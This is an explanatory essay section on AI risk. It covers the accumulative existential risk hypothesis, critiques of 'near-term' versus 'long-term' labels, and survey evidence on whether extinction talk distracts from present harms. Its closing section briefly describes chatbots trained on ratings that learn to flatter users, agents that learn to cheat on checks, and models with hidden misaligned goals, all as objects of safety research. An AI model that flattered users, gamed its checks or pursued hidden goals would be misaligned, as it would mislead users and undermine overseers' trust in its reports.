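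### Ordinary harms that add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh connects present harms to catastrophe without assuming that they share a cause with superintelligence. In the usual scenario, which she calls "decisive", a superintelligence abruptly causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Under her "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society, even without a superintelligence, until some event triggers a collapse from which it can't recover.

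Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and criminals have taken over household devices. Then a cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets collapse, and riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information. Governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts turn into larger wars.

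A calculation with invented numbers shows how such harms could matter without being the trigger. Suppose that a blackout of this size has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, and that a healthy society would fail to recover from one in 10,000 of them. The yearly risk of permanent collapse is

0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.000001

or one in a million. If years of disinformation and unemployment raised the chance of not recovering to one in 100, the yearly risk would be one in 10,000. It would be a hundred times higher even though blackouts had not become more frequent. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, had earlier argued that existing AI could increase existential risk in this indirect way.

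The hypothesis depends on how much AI reduces society's ability to recover, which nobody has measured. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a crisis can spread fast, but most of the disruption was temporary, so it is poor evidence for an irreversible collapse. She also considers the objection that the model is too complex to predict anything, and replies that the complexity makes it more realistic. That may be so, but a realistic model is still hard to test, and she accepts that the hypothesis needs simulations to support it.

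The accumulative hypothesis also links some harms to catastrophe more convincingly than others. Most of the damage in the 2040 scenario comes from cyberattacks, propaganda, surveillance and automation, which are mainly uses of foundation models and agents. Personal AI assistants contribute by manipulating people, but it is hard to see how other chatbot harms, such as loneliness or bad medical advice, would help cause a power grid failure.

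Kasirzadeh would keep central, international oversight for the most advanced AI and add a network of bodies that watch particular sectors and share what they find. Such a network might notice a slow build-up of smaller harms, which California's SB 53 would miss.

### "Near-term" and "long-term"

Researchers often call the harms of existing AI "near-term" and those of superintelligence "long-term". Kasirzadeh's scenario fits neither label, because in it familiar harms lead to a permanent catastrophe. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) argues that the labels mix up four dimensions, each of which is a spectrum. The table applies these dimensions to two risks.

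| Dimension | A teenager's dependence on a companion chatbot | Loss of control of a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities:** how advanced is the AI? | It exists | Far beyond existing systems |
| **Impacts:** how far into the future do the effects reach? | From now on, possibly for decades | From an unknown date, permanently |
| **Certainty:** how well do people understand the risk? | Users report it, but its causes and effects are unclear | It rests on disputed arguments |
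| **Extremity:** how large is the harm? | Usually limited to one person and those around them | Potentially everyone |

Harm from companion chatbots and catastrophe from superintelligence differ greatly in extremity and in the capabilities involved, but they don't divide neatly into "near-term" and "long-term" risks. If someone built an uncontrollable superintelligence in 2030, the catastrophe would come sooner than the effects of a companion chatbot on a fourteen-year-old's eventual marriage. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether the injustices of existing algorithms could make inequality permanent, which would be a long-term impact of AI with ordinary capabilities. They think researchers have neglected such cases, along with systems somewhat more advanced than today's, because neither fits the usual two labels.

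The labels can also hide what a disagreement is about. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts didn't expect superintelligence soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on when superintelligence arrives. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about whether work on the problem was important and could achieve anything yet.

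People who agree on all the facts may still choose to work on different problems. Some prefer to work on harms they understand well, while others prefer to work on the largest possible harms, even if the evidence for them is weak. Some also believe they owe more to people who are badly off now than to future generations. Sorting risks into chatbots, foundation models and superintelligence doesn't settle these disagreements, because it mainly reflects the first dimension, capabilities.

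### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harm

Many critics think the three problems already compete, and that superintelligence gets too much attention. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a House of Lords committee's warning that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers from problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation. The article adds that the fear of extinction reflects the priorities of rich countries, while people in poorer ones already suffer from misinformation campaigns. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, has made probably the most serious version of the charge, which is that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones diverts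 money and legislators' attention.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that after sixty years none of the conditions for an intelligence explosion had appeared, whereas job losses, bias and the concentration of power were evident. The claim that none had appeared has been harder to defend since METR estimated that AI had helped to roughly double the pace of progress at Anthropic, but that estimate doesn't make the harms any less real.

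Limited attention alone doesn't show that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes one version of the argument, which requires that such talk increase hype and investment, and that this draw attention away from present harms. The first step is doubtful, because the success of ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the worry about extinction. The second doesn't automatically follow. The paper does accept that technology executives can distract from present harms when they resist regulation and promise to regulate themselves.

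*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether news about extinction makes people care less about present harms. Its three survey experiments, run in 2024, had 10,800 participants, 1,500 from the United Kingdom and the rest from the United States. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and in the later studies also how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

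In the first study, headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points. In the third study, the headlines again raised the catastrophe ratings but had no clear effect on the ratings for immediate harms. In every group of that study, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

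One contrary result came from the second study, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the many comparisons, the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051), and it did not appear in the larger third study. So the experiments are fairly good evidence against a strong distraction effect on individual readers, at least right after they read a few headlines.

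The study's results are much weaker evidence about priorities, because participants could give every risk the highest rating, while a government has to divide a limited budget among programmes. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, goes too far in concluding from the study that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the study leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

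Existential risk has attracted money and political attention. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) mentions the British summit of 2023, California's SB 1047 and over $600 million that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, received for work on the subject. Critics who call this a distraction would have to show that some of the money or attention would otherwise have gone to present harms. Some examples count against this claim. In October 2023, after months of public warnings about extinction, President Biden signed an order on AI that also dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. California passed its laws on companion chatbots and frontier models in the same session, though nobody knows what else its legislators might have done with the time they spent on frontier models.

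Budget figures can support either side. Suppose a foundation spends $10 million a year on AI, all of it on present harms. Public alarm about extinction then leads it to spend $30 million a year, half on each problem. Spending on present harms rises from $10 million to $15 million, but its share of the budget falls from 100 to 50 per cent. A critic could correctly cite the smaller share and a defender the larger amount.

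Enthusiasm about AI, as well as concern about superintelligence, may draw attention away from present harms. Migineishvili (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analysed all 18 reports by US state AI committees and found that they emphasised AI's benefits more than its risks. The study doesn't test whether concern about superintelligence distracts from present harms.

Attention to present harms could even help people who worry about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue, partly from tests of campaign messages, that warnings of extinction have not mobilised people for long, and that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. But a campaigner who uses such messages could win parents' support for a remedy, such as a compute limit, that does not help children who depend on chatbots.

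### When work on one problem helps with another

Work on one safety problem helps most directly with another when it removes a cause they share. If a company learns that training on thumbs-up ratings has made its chatbot flatter people, changing the reward, and not just the app's system prompt, may improve every product built on the model. This might also help agents that run on the same model, but an agent that learned to cheat because it was rewarded for passing checks would need better checks.

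A safety fix has to remove the cause of misbehaviour rather than just hide the symptom. Schreiber and Goldstein discuss inoculation prompting, which openly asks for the unwanted behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it elsewhere. In one experiment this reduced misalignment from about 20 to 3 per cent, but the right prompts could bring much of it back. That might be good enough for a homework helper, but it would be a bad result for a system able to recognise when misbehaving would succeed.

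Findings also need to hold for more capable models, and developers can partly check this now by comparing models of different sizes. A team that tried Betley's experiment only on small open models would probably have found nothing. Wang and colleagues' method of examining a model's internals may be more useful for later systems than a list of harmful answers, since it sometimes revealed misalignment before ordinary tests did. But it could fail on a model whose hidden goal was unrelated to a toxic persona.

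Finally, the people who could use a finding have to hear about it. For instance, the expert testers' unease about the flattering version of GPT-4o could have given the people who train OpenAI's agents a reason to check their own rewards for a similar flaw, but only if someone had told them.
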